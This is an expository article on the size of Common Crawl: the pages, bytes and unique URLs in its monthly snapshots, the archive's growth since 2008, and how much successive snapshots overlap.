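# The size of Common Crawl in pages, bytes and tokens

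## What Common Crawl counts in a monthly snapshot

Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation, founded in 2007, that copies pages from the public web and lets anyone download them for free. Its archive begins in 2008 and, according to the organisation's home page, *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*, holds over 300 billion pages. Common Crawl releases a new snapshot, also called a crawl or dump, about once a month.

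Developers of large language models take training text from these snapshots, so anyone estimating how much text exists for training has good reason to ask how large Common Crawl is. The answer depends on what one counts. The snapshot for October 2026 is 371, 86 or 6 tebibytes in size, depending on which form of the data one means. (A tebibyte, TiB, is 2^40 bytes, or about 1.1 terabytes.)

### A sample of the web

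The number of pages in a monthly snapshot depends more on how many addresses the crawler is set to fetch than on the size of the web. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the dataset as a sample, which for most websites includes a random subset of the pages and rarely the whole site. According to *Common Crawl* (Nagel, 2023), a set of lecture slides by one of the organisation's engineers, the 3 billion pages of an average crawl at that time linked to more than 25 billion different addresses. The crawler put about 4 billion addresses on its fetch list and retrieved about 3 billion of them. The rest failed because of error responses, network trouble or refusals in robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner tells crawlers what not to fetch. In 2022 the limit was up to 35 million addresses for each of the highest-ranked domains and 1,000 for each domain in the long tail.

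Common Crawl states on its statistics pages that it tries to make every snapshot "a representative and diverse sample", but the Mozilla Foundation denies that the archive is representative. Nagel's slides give some support to Mozilla's view. The crawler runs from a data centre in Virginia and asks servers for English first, which probably inflates the share of English, and significant parts of the web, such as social media, are missing.

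*Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) defines the share of the web that a snapshot covers as c = M/N, where M is the number of addresses in the crawl and N is the number the crawler could in principle have collected. Common Crawl knows M but can't determine N from a single crawl. When Allison (2025) asked Common Crawl's mailing list what percentage of the web it covers, in *CC as % of the web?*, Henry Thompson of the University of Edinburgh answered 0%, "to quite a few decimal places", because servers now generate most pages on request and the number of possible pages has no limit. Rich Skrenta of Common Crawl agreed that the crawl is "by no means comprehensive".

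A single snapshot also doesn't include everything that Common Crawl holds from a given site. Common Crawl (2026) explained in a July post on measuring coverage that the crawler returns less and less often to pages that seldom change. A page missing from the latest snapshot may well be in an older one.

### Captures, addresses and digests

Each snapshot's name gives the year and week, so CC-MAIN-2026-43 is the snapshot for October 2026. A snapshot's basic unit is the page capture, which is one successful fetch of one web address (URL) at one time. If the crawler fetches the same address twice, the snapshot contains two captures and one unique URL.

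Common Crawl also records a content digest for every capture, which is a checksum of the page's exact bytes. Captures with identical bytes share a digest, and changing even one byte produces a different digest, so the number of different digests in a snapshot is the number of byte-for-byte distinct pages, regardless of their URLs.

A "page" here also contains less than a visitor sees in a browser. The crawler does not fetch images or style sheets, and Thompson pointed out in the same exchange that it keeps only the server's initial response, whereas a browser may make dozens or hundreds of further requests to complete a modern page.

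Language models read text in tokens, which average about four bytes each in English. The October release includes page and byte counts but no token count, so any token figure for it must be calculated separately.

### The October 2026 release

The October snapshot was the newest that Common Crawl had listed as of late November 2026. According to Common Crawl's *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), published on 21 October, the crawler ran from 5 to 18 October and collected 2.16 billion pages, or 371.19 TiB of uncompressed content. The snapshot includes 830.1 million URLs that no earlier snapshot contained.

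The captures come from 41.4 million hosts and 34.3 million registered domains, an average of 52 captures per host and 63 per registered domain. A host is a full server name such as en.wikipedia.org; the registered domain, wikipedia.org, includes all the hosts under it. *ClueWeb22* (2022), which describes a research collection of ten billion web documents, reported an average of 83 pages per domain in Common Crawl for July 2022 to show how thinly it samples each site. Capture counts vary widely from site to site, since the crawler's allowance for a top domain was 35,000 times the allowance for an obscure one.

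The 371.19 TiB is the size of the fetched pages before compression, and most of it is HTML code, not readable text. Nobody downloads the snapshot in that form. Common Crawl distributes it as compressed files in three main formats, each divided into 100,000 files:

| Form of the data | Contents | TiB | Terabytes | Average per capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed content | Fetched pages before compression | 371.19 | 408.1 | 189 kB |
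| WARC files, compressed | Pages as fetched, with the record of each request and response | 86.19 | 94.8 | 44 kB |
| WAT files, compressed | Metadata: headers, page titles and the like, links | 14.06 | 15.5 | 7 kB |
| WET files, compressed | Plain text extracted from the HTML | 5.85 | 6.4 | 3 kB |

The averages are the total bytes divided by the number of captures (with 1 kB as 1,000 bytes):

- Uncompressed: 371.19 × 2^40 ÷ 2.16 billion ≈ 188,900 bytes
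- WARC: 86.19 × 2^40 ÷ 2.16 billion ≈ 43,900 bytes
- WAT: 14.06 × 2^40 ÷ 2.16 billion ≈ 7,200 bytes
- WET: 5.85 × 2^40 ÷ 2.16 billion ≈ 3,000 bytes

Common Crawl rounds the page count to the nearest ten million, which can shift these results by about 0.25%. The results are means, so very long pages raise them, although the crawler truncates any response larger than 5 MiB.

The snapshot shrinks from 371 to 86 TiB when compressed, a ratio of 4.3:1. This is within the range of 4:1 to 5:1 that *esCorpius* (2022), a Spanish text corpus built from Common Crawl, reported for individual WARC files. One October file holds about 21,600 captures and takes up about 0.95 gigabytes.

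The reduction from 86 to 6 TiB involves discarding material. WET files contain text without markup, and *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl* (2024) notes that they cover only HTML responses. PDFs and other formats add to the page count and to the WARC files, but not to the WET text. Hugging Face (2026) found that about 90% of the captures in the April 2026 crawl were HTML. If October had the same share, the average would be about 3.3 kB of compressed text per HTML page. That text still includes menus, headers and footers, which the extraction does not remove.

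The compressed WET files are 6.8% of the size of the compressed WARC files. This only approximates the share of the average page that is text, because plain text and HTML do not compress equally well. Dividing 5.85 by 371.19 gives 1.6%, but that compares a compressed size with an uncompressed one.

All three sizes correctly describe the same snapshot. The unpacked pages take up 371 TiB, the pages as fetched are an 86 TiB download, and the text alone is about 6 TiB. In terabytes, these sizes are 408, 95 and 6.4, so the figures are even easier to confuse when writers leave out the unit or the format. The complete download is 109.4 TiB, including 2.72 TiB of error responses and redirects, 0.15 TiB of robots.txt files and 0.43 TiB of indexes.

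### Where the figures come from

The release announcements are the most convenient source and give rounded totals. The underlying records are in the URL index, a table with one row per capture. Each row lists the page's address, fetch time, detected language, file type and position in the WARC files, so a user can retrieve a single page without downloading the rest.

Common Crawl announced 2.19 billion web pages for April 2026, which matches the count of about 2.19 billion rows that Hugging Face found for that crawl in the part of the index that covers the WARC files. The announced number therefore counts captures, including repeats, and excludes failed fetches, which Common Crawl stores separately. For the autumn 2023 crawl, *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl* lists 3.445 billion successful retrievals out of 4.089 billion requests of all kinds, or 84%.

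For figures beyond the headline ones, Common Crawl's public statistics pages plot captures, unique URLs, unique digests, hosts and domains for every crawl, and offer the numbers behind the main plots as CSV files. In July 2024 Common Crawl (2024) began to publish many of the same tables on Hugging Face, along with crawler metrics such as the length of the fetch list and the numbers of redirects and failures. Common Crawl (2016) documents the method in the notes to its statistics software. One program counts the items in the URL index files, and a second adds up the results.

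By default, the software estimates the number of unique URLs and digests with HyperLogLog, which uses hashed values to approximate how many different items a list contains without keeping the whole list in memory. Common Crawl puts the error at 1%, or about 20 million for a snapshot of 2.16 billion captures.

Common Crawl's home page still advertises 3 to 5 billion new pages a month, but no release of 2026 up to October exceeded 2.3 billion captures. All of these statistics "document the crawl as it ships" (Paris, Celikkanat and Foppiano, 2026, *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*) and do not model the web that the crawler samples.

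### Why captures, unique URLs and digests differ

In *Pages versus URLs, and uniqueness of WAT file entries*, Thompson (2017) asked on the Common Crawl mailing list how the April 2014 snapshot could contain 2.64 billion pages but only 1.72 billion URLs. Sebastian Nagel replied that the fetch list never contains the same URL twice, but the crawler follows redirects without checking where they lead.

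Suppose the fetch list contains addresses A and B, and B redirects to A. The crawler fetches A and stores a capture, then requests B, follows the redirect and stores a second capture of A. These are two captures of one unique URL. They have the same digest if A sent identical bytes both times, but different digests if the content changed between fetches, as it would on a page that prints the current time.

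This happens often because many sites redirect outdated addresses to the home page or a login page instead of returning an error. The crawl runs in 100 segments, and each segment can hold an address only once, so no address can have more than 100 captures in one snapshot. Tom Morris, another participant in the discussion, examined 1% of the April 2014 index and found 26.2 million captures of 17.0 million addresses, with some addresses captured as many as 70 times.

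Different URLs can also return the same page, which lowers the number of digests but not the number of URLs. In Morris's sample, 30% of the unique URLs differed from another only in the parameters after the question mark, and such parameters often don't change the content.

The digest count can accordingly fall on either side of the URL count, as two rows from *Can Common Crawl reliably track persistent identifier (PID) use over time?* (2018) illustrate:

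| Snapshot | Captures | Unique URLs | Unique digests (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | 2,641,371,316 | 1,718,646,762 | 2,250,363,653 |
| April 2015 | 2,115,818,059 | 1,934,559,347 | 1,910,978,257 |

In April 2014, 35% of captures repeated a URL already in the snapshot. Many of the repeats had slightly different bytes, so there were over 500 million more distinct digests than distinct URLs. A year later, the share of repeats had dropped to 8.6%, and there were 1.2% fewer digests than URLs, a gap hardly larger than the error of the estimate.

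A digest count can still include the same article more than once, because copies that differ only in a timestamp or a list of recent headlines have different digests. Nagel considered such near-duplicates a more important problem than exact duplicates.

By 2017 the crawler was flagging known duplicates and revisiting them less often, and Nagel put the share of repeated addresses at 1 to 2%. If that rate still holds, the October 2026 snapshot contains between 22 and 43 million extra captures. The lower figure is about as large as the error in the URL estimate, so the published statistics for recent snapshots can show that few addresses are repeated within a month, but not precisely how many.

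## How the archive has grown since 2008

The October 2026 snapshot has about 30% fewer captures than the average snapshot of 2022. The archive as a whole is still growing, by roughly 8% a year in captures and 12% in stored bytes.

### From yearly crawls to monthly ones

Nagel divides the history of the crawl into three phases, according to where the crawler got its addresses. From 2008 to 2012, Common Crawl used a crawler that Ahad Rana had written for it. The crawler ran for months at a time, and Common Crawl released the results about once a year. These crawls produced three datasets, which together contain 8.5 billion captures and 130 TiB of data. The first crawl ran from 9 May 2008 to 9 January 2009 and the last of these from 27 January to 5 June 2012, according to skeptric's *Common Crawl Time Ranges*, which takes the dates from the code of a tool for searching the archive.

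These crawls are in ARC files, a format that WARC has since replaced. Nagel does not say whether the 130 TiB is a compressed size, but it probably is, because it works out to 17 kB per capture, compared with 51 kB of uncompressed content per page in the 2013 crawl.

In 2013 Common Crawl switched to Apache Nutch, an open-source crawler, and largely stopped looking for addresses itself. Blekko, a web search engine, donated its rankings and metadata for 140 million sites and 22 billion pages, so the crawler only had to fetch pages from a list. This made more frequent releases practical, and Common Crawl began to aim for one a month. The continuous donations ended in early 2015. Common Crawl notes on its statistics pages that consecutive snapshots together covered fewer different addresses after that. Other donors occasionally supplied lists of up to 400 million addresses, which Nagel considered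 too few for the crawler.

Since autumn 2016 Common Crawl has been able to extend the crawl on its own. The October 2016 snapshot contained 3.25 billion captures, and 2 billion of its URLs (about 62% of the captures) were new. It still had some outside help, since Common Crawl thanked a company called webxtrakt for a list of 14 million European domain names. By 2023 the crawler had three sources of its own for each crawl:

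- about 4 billion links sampled from the preceding crawl
- about 4 billion addresses from 20 million sitemaps, the files in which sites list their own pages
- about 1.5 billion fresh links from a one-day crawl that started at 40 million home pages

The change of source greatly affected what the snapshots contained. In Common Crawl's table of top-level domains, European country domains such as .de and .fr made up 23% of pages in 2012, 6% in 2013 and under 5% in 2015. Their share rose to 13% in 2016 and 21% in 2017. Snapshots from the years of donated lists are therefore hard to compare with later ones, even when the page counts are similar.

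Writers give 2007, 2008 or 2013 as the archive's starting date. Gil Elbaz founded the organisation in 2007, according to Common Crawl's *About* page, and Common Crawl advertises a "free and open corpus since 2007" on its home page, but the oldest captures date from May 2008. The 2013 date comes from the WARC files, the table version of the URL index and the plots of cumulative size, which all begin that year. An analyst who relies on them leaves out the 8.5 billion captures in ARC files, about 2.5% of the present total.

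### Fewer and heavier pages

The page counts and sizes in the table below come from Common Crawl's release announcements. The last column is the average page size, which for August 2018 is 220 × 2^40 bytes ÷ 2.65 billion pages ≈ 91 kB.

| Snapshot | Pages (billions) | Uncompressed content (TiB) | kB per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | about 2 | 93 (announced as 102 TB) | 51 |
| October 2016 | 3.25 | not announced | – |
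| July 2018 | 3.25 | 255 | 86 |
| August 2018 | 2.65 | 220 | 91 |
| August 2019 | 2.95 | 260 | 97 |
| September 2020 | 3.45 | 345 | 110 |
| October 2021 | 3.3 | 360 | 120 |
| May 2022 | 3.45 | 420 | 134 |
| November/December 2023 | 3.35 | 454 | 149 |
| July 2024 | 2.5 | 360 | 158 |
| February 2025 | 2.6 | 402 | 170 |
| March 2025 | 2.74 | 455 | 183 |
| April 2025 | 2.74 | 468 | 188 |
| October 2025 | 2.61 | 468 | 197 |
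| March 2026 | 1.97 | 344.64 | 192 |
| October 2026 | 2.16 | 371.19 | 189 |

Between May 2022 and October 2026, the number of pages in a snapshot fell by 37%, but the average page grew by 41%, so the uncompressed size fell by only 12%. Comparing snapshots by their size in TiB therefore hides most of the decline in pages.

The average page roughly doubled in size between August 2018 and April 2025. It has changed little since then, staying between 181 and 197 kB in every release with published figures from April 2025 to October 2026.

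Common Crawl gives no specific reason for the fall in page counts. On its statistics pages, it attributes fluctuations in general to the supply of addresses, the policy on revisiting pages and problems in running the crawler. The May 2022 snapshot covered 45 million hosts with an average of 77 captures each, and the October 2026 snapshot covered 41.4 million hosts with an average of 52. Most of the fall therefore came from fetching fewer pages per host.

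### Snapshots per year

Common Crawl has not always released a snapshot every month. It published 12 in 2019 but only five in 2023, and returned to a monthly schedule in spring 2024. The first two crawls of 2022 were three and a half months apart, and there was another gap between June 2023 and that autumn. Common Crawl counts the May 2024 snapshot as its 100th, which makes the October 2026 snapshot the 129th.

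Annual totals depend on this schedule at least as much as on the size of each snapshot:

| Period | Snapshots | Captures (billions) | Uncompressed content (TiB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 12 | 32.3* | 2,800* |
| 2020 | 9 | 25.7 | 2,505 |
| 2021 | 9 | 26.2 | 2,800 |
| 2022 | 6 | 18.6 | 2,205 |
| 2023 | 5 | 16.1 | 2,100* |
| 2024 | 10 | 26.5* | 3,800* |
| 2025 | 12 | 30.3* | 5,100* |
| November 2025 to October 2026 | 12 | 25.9 | 4,404 |

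The totals are sums of the announced figures. An asterisk marks a total that includes an estimate for one or two snapshots. The estimated page count or average page size is the mean of the values for the snapshots before and after. For example, the estimate for June 2025 is 2.45 billion pages, the mean of May (2.47 billion) and July (2.42 billion). The last two rows overlap by two months.

The 12 snapshots up to October 2026 contain 40% more captures than the six snapshots of 2022, and twice as many bytes. Compared with the 12 snapshots of 2019, they contain 20% fewer captures but 57% more bytes. Common Crawl added about 31.2 billion captures and 5,170 TiB in the 12 months to October 2025. In the following 12 months, it added 17% fewer captures and 15% fewer bytes.

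### Breaks in the series

Two changes in how the crawler worked make the recent figures harder to compare.

The first is the limit on the size of a single response. Until February 2025 the crawler cut off anything longer than 1 MiB, and from March 2025 it allowed 5 MiB. Nagel and Vaughan (2025), in *March 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*, measured the effect against the February crawl:

| Measure | February 2025 | March 2025 |
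|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed content | 403 TiB | 455 TiB |
| Compressed WARC files | 82.17 TiB | 96.67 TiB |
| Truncated documents, all types | 2.25% | 0.14% |
| Truncated PDFs | 25.7% | 6.8% |
| Truncated HTML pages | 2.2% | 0.04% |

Nagel and Vaughan attribute the 13% increase in content to the new limit, saying that the two crawls fetched almost the same number of pages. However, the announced page counts differ by about 5% (2.6 and 2.74 billion), so the increase per page is about 7%, or between 5 and 9% allowing for rounding in the February figure. This is small compared with the 86% growth in the average page between August 2018 and February 2025, under the old limit.

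The second break comes from a faulty configuration of the list of sites that the crawler must avoid. According to Common Crawl's *Some 2–Level CCTLDs Excluded*, it blocked 23 domain endings, including co.uk, com.br, com.au and co.jp, from 22 September 2022 until 27 October 2023. Sites such as example.co.uk therefore could not appear in the six snapshots from September/October 2022 to September/October 2023.

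The yearly shares of pages give an idea of the damage:

| Domain | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .uk | 2.38% | 1.75% | 0.77% | 2.09% |
| .br | 1.40% | 1.05% | 0.49% | 1.41% |
| .au | 1.05% | 0.80% | 0.41% | 1.05% |

In 2023 these three countries' combined share was about 3 percentage points lower than in 2021. The total number of pages did not fall correspondingly, and the affected snapshots still had at least 3.1 billion pages. The crawler evidently filled its fetch list with pages from elsewhere. The error therefore had little effect on the size of the archive, though it matters a good deal to anyone who wants British, Brazilian or Australian text from those months.

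Common Crawl's *Errata* page lists many smaller faults, one of which affects estimates of text but not page counts. Before the November 2016 crawl, the software that makes the WET files did not correctly detect the character encoding of pages that didn't use UTF-8, so some of the extracted text from those years is garbled.

### The cumulative total

*Timestamping a giant record of the Web* (Project Timestamper, 2026) counts 339 billion page captures over 18 years, a more exact figure than the "over 300 billion pages spanning 15 years" on Common Crawl's home page. The count includes the September 2026 snapshot but not the October one. The project recorded cryptographic hashes of the archive's index on the Bitcoin blockchain so that anyone can later check whether a captured page existed in the same form on 26 September 2026.

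Project Timestamper does not say whether its 339 billion includes failed fetches and robots.txt files. The question arises because it hashed blocks of index entries, and Common Crawl's indexes for recent crawls also list redirects, errors and robots.txt files. One way to settle it is to add up the successful captures separately. In early February 2023 Nagel put the total at 240 billion, and the later releases can be added to that:

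- Up to early February 2023: 240 billion
- 2023: 16.1 billion
- 2024: 26.5 billion
- 2025: 30.3 billion
- January to September 2026: 19.3 billion
- Total: 332 billion

This total is 2% below Project Timestamper's count, and the rounding of Nagel's figure could explain most of the gap. Counting failed fetches would make a much larger difference. In the autumn 2023 crawl, there were 19% as many requests that did not yield a page as requests that did. At that rate, the snapshots since 2020 alone would add about 30 billion entries and bring the total above 360 billion.

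The number of blocks also supports this. The index has about 134 million blocks of up to 3,000 entries each, so it can hold up to 402 billion entries. If most of the blocks are full, the index has about 60 billion entries beyond the 339 billion, and these are probably redirects, errors and robots.txt files.

The 339 billion therefore almost certainly excludes failed fetches. It probably excludes robots.txt files too, though the evidence is weaker. Common Crawl stores both separately from the pages, so a count of "web page" captures would naturally omit them. But this comparison can't confirm that robots.txt files were left out, because there are too few of them to stand out. A crawl covers at most about 60 million hosts, so the roughly 100 crawls since autumn 2016 would have produced at most about 6 billion such files.

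The home page's figure is thus correct but old. The archive passed 300 billion in about April 2025 if we count back from 339 billion, or in July 2025 if we count forward from Nagel's 240 billion. The "15 years" is also out of date, because the first crawl began more than 18 years ago. These totals count every capture of a page, so the number of different addresses is much smaller.

The *About* page gives the archive's total size as "more than 10 petabytes" in one place and more than 10 PiB in another (10 PiB is 11.3 petabytes). Both figures must refer to compressed files, because the uncompressed content of the snapshots from 2020 to 2022 and the latest 12 snapshots alone comes to 11.6 PiB.

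A rough calculation supports the larger unit. In early 2023 the archive took up 7 PiB, of which 5 PiB were WARC and ARC files and 2 PiB were derived formats such as WAT and WET. Common Crawl has published 37 snapshots since. The three main formats together take up 122 TiB in the March 2025 snapshot and, according to Common Crawl's *February 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), 100 TiB in the February 2026 snapshot. If the others are similar in size, the 37 snapshots add 3.6 to 4.4 PiB, for a present total of about 11 PiB.

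### Present growth

The snapshots from October 2025 to September 2026 contain 26.3 billion captures. They brought the archive's total from 312.7 billion to 339 billion, an increase of 8.4%. The same calculation using Nagel's total gives about 15% for 2020. Common Crawl added nearly the same number of captures in both periods, but the archive was only about half as large at the start of 2020.

Stored bytes are growing faster than captures. Twelve snapshots of roughly 105 TiB each add 1.2 PiB, or about 12%, a year to an archive that held about 10 PiB at the start of the period. Recent pages are much larger than the archive's average, so the same number of captures takes up more space than it used to.

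### Does the archive gain 3 to 5 billion new pages a month?

The home page's claim of "3–5 billion new pages" a month no longer holds, but if "new pages" means captures, the lower end was once accurate for many releases. Of the 24 snapshots from 2020 to 2022, 11 had at least 3 billion pages, as did all five from 2023. But releases weren't monthly in those years, so the archive's growth averaged about 2.1 billion captures a month in 2020 and 1.3 billion in 2023.

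Only the January 2025 snapshot has reached 3 billion pages since Common Crawl returned to a monthly schedule, according to its announced figures. The latest 12 snapshots average 2.16 billion, and no release in the tables above comes near 5 billion. The October 2017 crawl was probably larger than any of them, since Nagel reports that 56 million spam pages made up 1.5% of it, which implies about 3.7 billion pages. According to a reply in the mailing-list thread *New to Common Crawl*, staffing and resources limited crawls to 3 billion pages a month at the time.

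The home page's claim is even less accurate if "new pages" means addresses that no earlier snapshot contained. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 479 million new URLs, which is 16% of the lower figure on the home page. The October release reports 830.1 million, or 28%. Even the October 2016 crawl, with an exceptional 2 billion new URLs, fell short of the lower figure. The *About* page, which says that each crawl typically contains more than two billion pages, is a better guide to the current rate.

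## How much the snapshots repeat one another

About 60% of the captures in the October 2026 snapshot are of URLs that Common Crawl had already archived. Pages change between visits, so the content at those URLs is not always old. A snapshot can repeat an earlier one's URLs, its exact bytes, or nearly the same text. URLs recur often, but exact bytes recur so rarely that the repeats barely show up in Common Crawl's own statistics. Near-identical text matters most to anyone collecting training data and is the hardest to count.

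### New and revisited addresses

Common Crawl sorts captures into new URLs, revisits (URLs that an earlier snapshot contains) and duplicates (further captures of a URL within the same snapshot). In October 2026, 830.1 million of the 2.16 billion captures (38%) were new URLs. If duplicates still made up 1 to 2% of captures, as they did in 2017, about 60% (1.3 billion) were revisits.

The share of new URLs varies a good deal from one release to the next:

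| Snapshot | Pages (billions) | New URLs (billions) | New URLs as a share of pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 3.1 | 0.96 | 31% |
| October 2020 | 2.71 | 1.5 | 55% |
| November/December 2020 | 2.64 | 1.4 | 53% |
| July/August 2021 | 3.15 | 1.0 | 32% |
| August 2022 | 2.55 | 1.3 | 51% |
| May/June 2023 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 32% |
| August 2024 | 2.3 | 0.849 | 37% |
| October 2024 | 2.49 | 1.03 | 41% |
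| November 2024 | 2.68 | 0.979 | 37% |
| December 2024 | 2.64 | 1.05 | 40% |
| February 2026 | 2.1 | 0.626 | 30% |
| April 2026 | 2.19 | 0.661 | 30% |
| June 2026 | 2.10 | 0.479 | 23% |
| August 2026 | 2.14 | 0.7 | 33% |
| October 2026 | 2.16 | 0.830 | 38% |

The figures come from the release announcements. Common Crawl first reported 2.62 billion new URLs for November 2024, which would have been 98% of the snapshot, but later corrected the number to 979,434,997.

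According to the totals that Common Crawl announced, the nine snapshots of 2021 had an average of 1.23 billion new URLs each, or 42% of their captures. The five snapshots of 2026 in the table average 0.66 billion, or 31%. New URLs per snapshot have fallen by nearly half, while captures have fallen by about a quarter. The share of new URLs can also change quickly, and it rose from 23% in June 2026 to 38% in October, although the two snapshots are almost the same size.

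A new URL doesn't necessarily lead to new text, and the text at a revisited URL, such as a newspaper's home page, may be entirely different each time.

### Different addresses in the whole archive

In early February 2023, Nagel counted 70 billion unique URLs among the archive's 240 billion captures (29%). The three crawls from 2008 to 2012 contained much less repetition, with 6.7 billion unique URLs in 8.5 billion captures (79%), as one would expect from so few crawls.

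Common Crawl has released 37 snapshots since Nagel's count. Averages since 2023 range from 0.66 to 1.0 billion new URLs per snapshot. At that rate, the 37 snapshots would have added 24 to 37 billion URLs, and the archive would now hold roughly 100 billion different URLs in about 341 billion captures, nearly the same ratio as in Nagel's count.

*CCAligned* (2019), a collection of web documents paired across languages, found more repetition. It combined 68 snapshots published from 2013 to 2020 and kept only the longest document for each URL, which reduced 169.4 billion documents to 29.6 billion, or 17%. Part of the difference comes from the period covered. Common Crawl added roughly 30 billion new URLs from 2020 to 2022, so about 40 billion of Nagel's 70 billion URLs date from 2019 or earlier, or 24% of the roughly 170 billion captures in the archive by then. Most of the remaining gap probably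 arises because *CCAligned* normalised URLs before comparing them, which merged variants that Common Crawl counts separately.

### Measuring the overlap between two snapshots

Common Crawl publishes the overlap between each pair of snapshots as a Jaccard similarity, the number of items in both snapshots divided by the number of distinct items in either. Containment, the share of one snapshot's items that also occur in the other, is often easier to interpret.

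Suppose two snapshots have 2 billion URLs each and share 800 million. Together they have 3.2 billion different URLs, so the Jaccard similarity is 0.8 ÷ 3.2 = 0.25, but the containment is 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.4. For sets of equal size, the conversion is:

- containment = 2J ÷ (1 + J)
- J = containment ÷ (2 − containment)

The formulas do not hold for snapshots of different sizes, whose containment also depends on which snapshot is compared with the other. For example, if a set of 2.55 billion URLs lay wholly inside a set of 3.45 billion, its containment in the larger set would be 1, but the Jaccard similarity of the two sets would be 0.74.

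The published overlaps rely on HyperLogLog, the method that Common Crawl also uses to estimate unique URLs. HyperLogLog uses a hash function to turn each URL into a string of seemingly random bits. About one in 1,024 (2^10) different URLs produces a string that begins with ten zeros, so the longest run of leading zeros roughly indicates how many different URLs there are. Repeated URLs don't affect the estimate, because the same URL always produces the same string.

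A single string with an unusually long run could make such an estimate far too high, so HyperLogLog divides the URLs among thousands of groups, records the longest run in each, and averages the results. With m groups the typical error is about 1.04 ÷ √m, so an error of 1% requires about 11,000 groups, which fit into a few kilobytes of memory.

To estimate the number of items in the union of two snapshots, the program keeps the longer of their two runs for each group. The number of shared items is then the first snapshot's count plus the second's, minus the union's. All three estimates have errors, which are about 20, 20 and 40 million when each snapshot has 2 billion items and they overlap little. If these errors are independent, the shared count is typically off by √(20² + 20² + 40²) ≈ 49 million, or about 0.012 in Jaccard similarity. That is small compared with a similarity of 0.25, but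 it can exceed a similarity of 0.01.

### Why exact copies are rare

*Common Crawl requirement to power a decent search engine*, a forum answer, reports that two snapshots overlap by up to 20% in URLs and typically by less than 2% in content digests. The answer describes the digest figure as a Jaccard similarity, which means that two snapshots of equal size typically share less than about 4% of their digests. If the URL figure is also a Jaccard similarity, they share at most a third of their URLs. These figures are only a rough guide, because the answer paraphrases a reader's comment on Common Crawl's plots.

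*ClueWeb22* also found little overlap in URLs between the July and August 2022 snapshots, but a large overlap in domains. Common Crawl warns that the estimated overlaps in content are about as small as the estimates' 1% error.

For snapshots that share a third of their URLs, a digest overlap of only 4% means that at most about 12% of the shared URLs returned exactly the same bytes both times (0.039 ÷ 0.333). Any changed byte alters the digest, so a new date or a different advert is enough to make a revisited page count as different.

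*The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection* (2021) cites an experiment in which Adar and colleagues repeatedly crawled 55,000 URLs over five weeks. Two-thirds of the pages changed, mostly only slightly. Common Crawl revisits slow-changing pages less often, which probably reduces the digest overlap further, because those pages are the most likely to yield identical bytes.

### The urn model

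Two snapshots may share few URLs because addresses have disappeared from the web or because the crawler happened to choose different ones. Paris and colleagues separate these causes with an urn model from probability theory. The urn represents the crawlable web and contains N URLs. Before each new crawl, a fraction α of the URLs survives and new ones replace the rest. The crawler then draws a random sample of a fraction c of the urn's URLs.

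A URL from one crawl has a probability of α^t of surviving for t rounds. If it survives, the crawler picks it again with probability c. The expected containment is therefore:

containment after t rounds = c × α^t

The logarithm of the containment falls linearly as t increases. The line's slope gives α and its intercept gives c, so overlaps between past crawls are enough to estimate how much of the crawlable web each crawl covered.

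Paris and colleagues applied the model to the German Academic Web, an archive of German university sites. They used 15 crawls from December 2013 to December 2021, each of which started from about 150 university domains and stopped after roughly 100 million records. The fit was close (R² = 0.95) and gave c = 0.46 and α = 0.73 a year. For two crawls one year apart:

- URLs in both crawls: 0.46 × 0.73 ≈ 34%
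- URLs that survived but that the second crawl missed: 0.54 × 0.73 ≈ 39%
- URLs that disappeared: 1 − 0.73 = 27%

Two-thirds of the first crawl's URLs are missing from the second, but most of the missing URLs still exist. Crawls two years apart are expected to share 0.46 × 0.73² ≈ 25% of their URLs, and crawls five years apart 10%. Half of the URLs disappear in about 2.2 years.

The model also explains how a crawl can share few URLs with any one earlier crawl and still contain few new ones. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* derives the long-run share of new URLs per crawl as (1 − α) ÷ (1 − α(1 − c)). The German crawls were half a year apart, so α per round is √0.73 ≈ 0.854 and the share of new URLs is 0.146 ÷ (1 − 0.854 × 0.54) ≈ 27%. A typical crawl would share 39% of its URLs (0.46 × 0.854) with the one before it, but 73% with all earlier crawls. Common Crawl's figures follow the same pattern.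 Two snapshots share at most about a third of their URLs, but roughly 60% of captures are of URLs already captured in an earlier snapshot.

Real crawlers, however, favour well-connected pages instead of sampling at random, so some URLs are far more likely than others to recur. The model also assumes that the urn stays about the same size, and it counts a URL as surviving even if its content has completely changed.

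### A persistent core of domains

*Measuring What the Crawler Sees* tests the simple model on 51 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2025, using domains instead of URLs. It estimates c and α once from the overlaps between pairs of snapshots and once from the growth in the number of different domains as snapshots accumulate. The two sets of estimates would agree if every domain behaved alike, but they clearly differ.

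A model with two groups of domains fits better. A core, with share κ of the urn, survives indefinitely and appears in every crawl, while the rest come and go as before:

containment after t rounds = κ + (1 − κ) × c × α^t

Both methods then give κ ≈ 0.4. Their estimates of c for the domains outside the core still differ somewhat, which suggests that those domains also vary among themselves.

The 0.4 is a share of the domains that the crawler could fetch. The core's share of the domains in a single snapshot is higher, because each snapshot includes every core domain but only some of the others. With a coverage of 0.78, the paper's value for Common Crawl's domains, the core's share is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.78) ≈ 46%. Strictly, the containment formula should use this share as its floor rather than κ, though the difference is small here.

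The 40% figure is for domains, and a domain counts as repeated even if two snapshots contain entirely different pages from it, so the figure does not mean that 40% of pages recur. For the German Academic Web, where the same model works with URLs, the core is only about 6%. That archive uses a different crawler with a different purpose, so its figure cannot simply be applied to Common Crawl, but it illustrates how much the result depends on whether the model uses domains or URLs.

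### Near-identical text

Developers usually find pages that differ only in a date or a menu by extracting the text and comparing it with MinHash. It splits each document into overlapping word sequences and estimates the Jaccard similarity of the resulting sets from a short list of hash values, without comparing every pair of documents in full.

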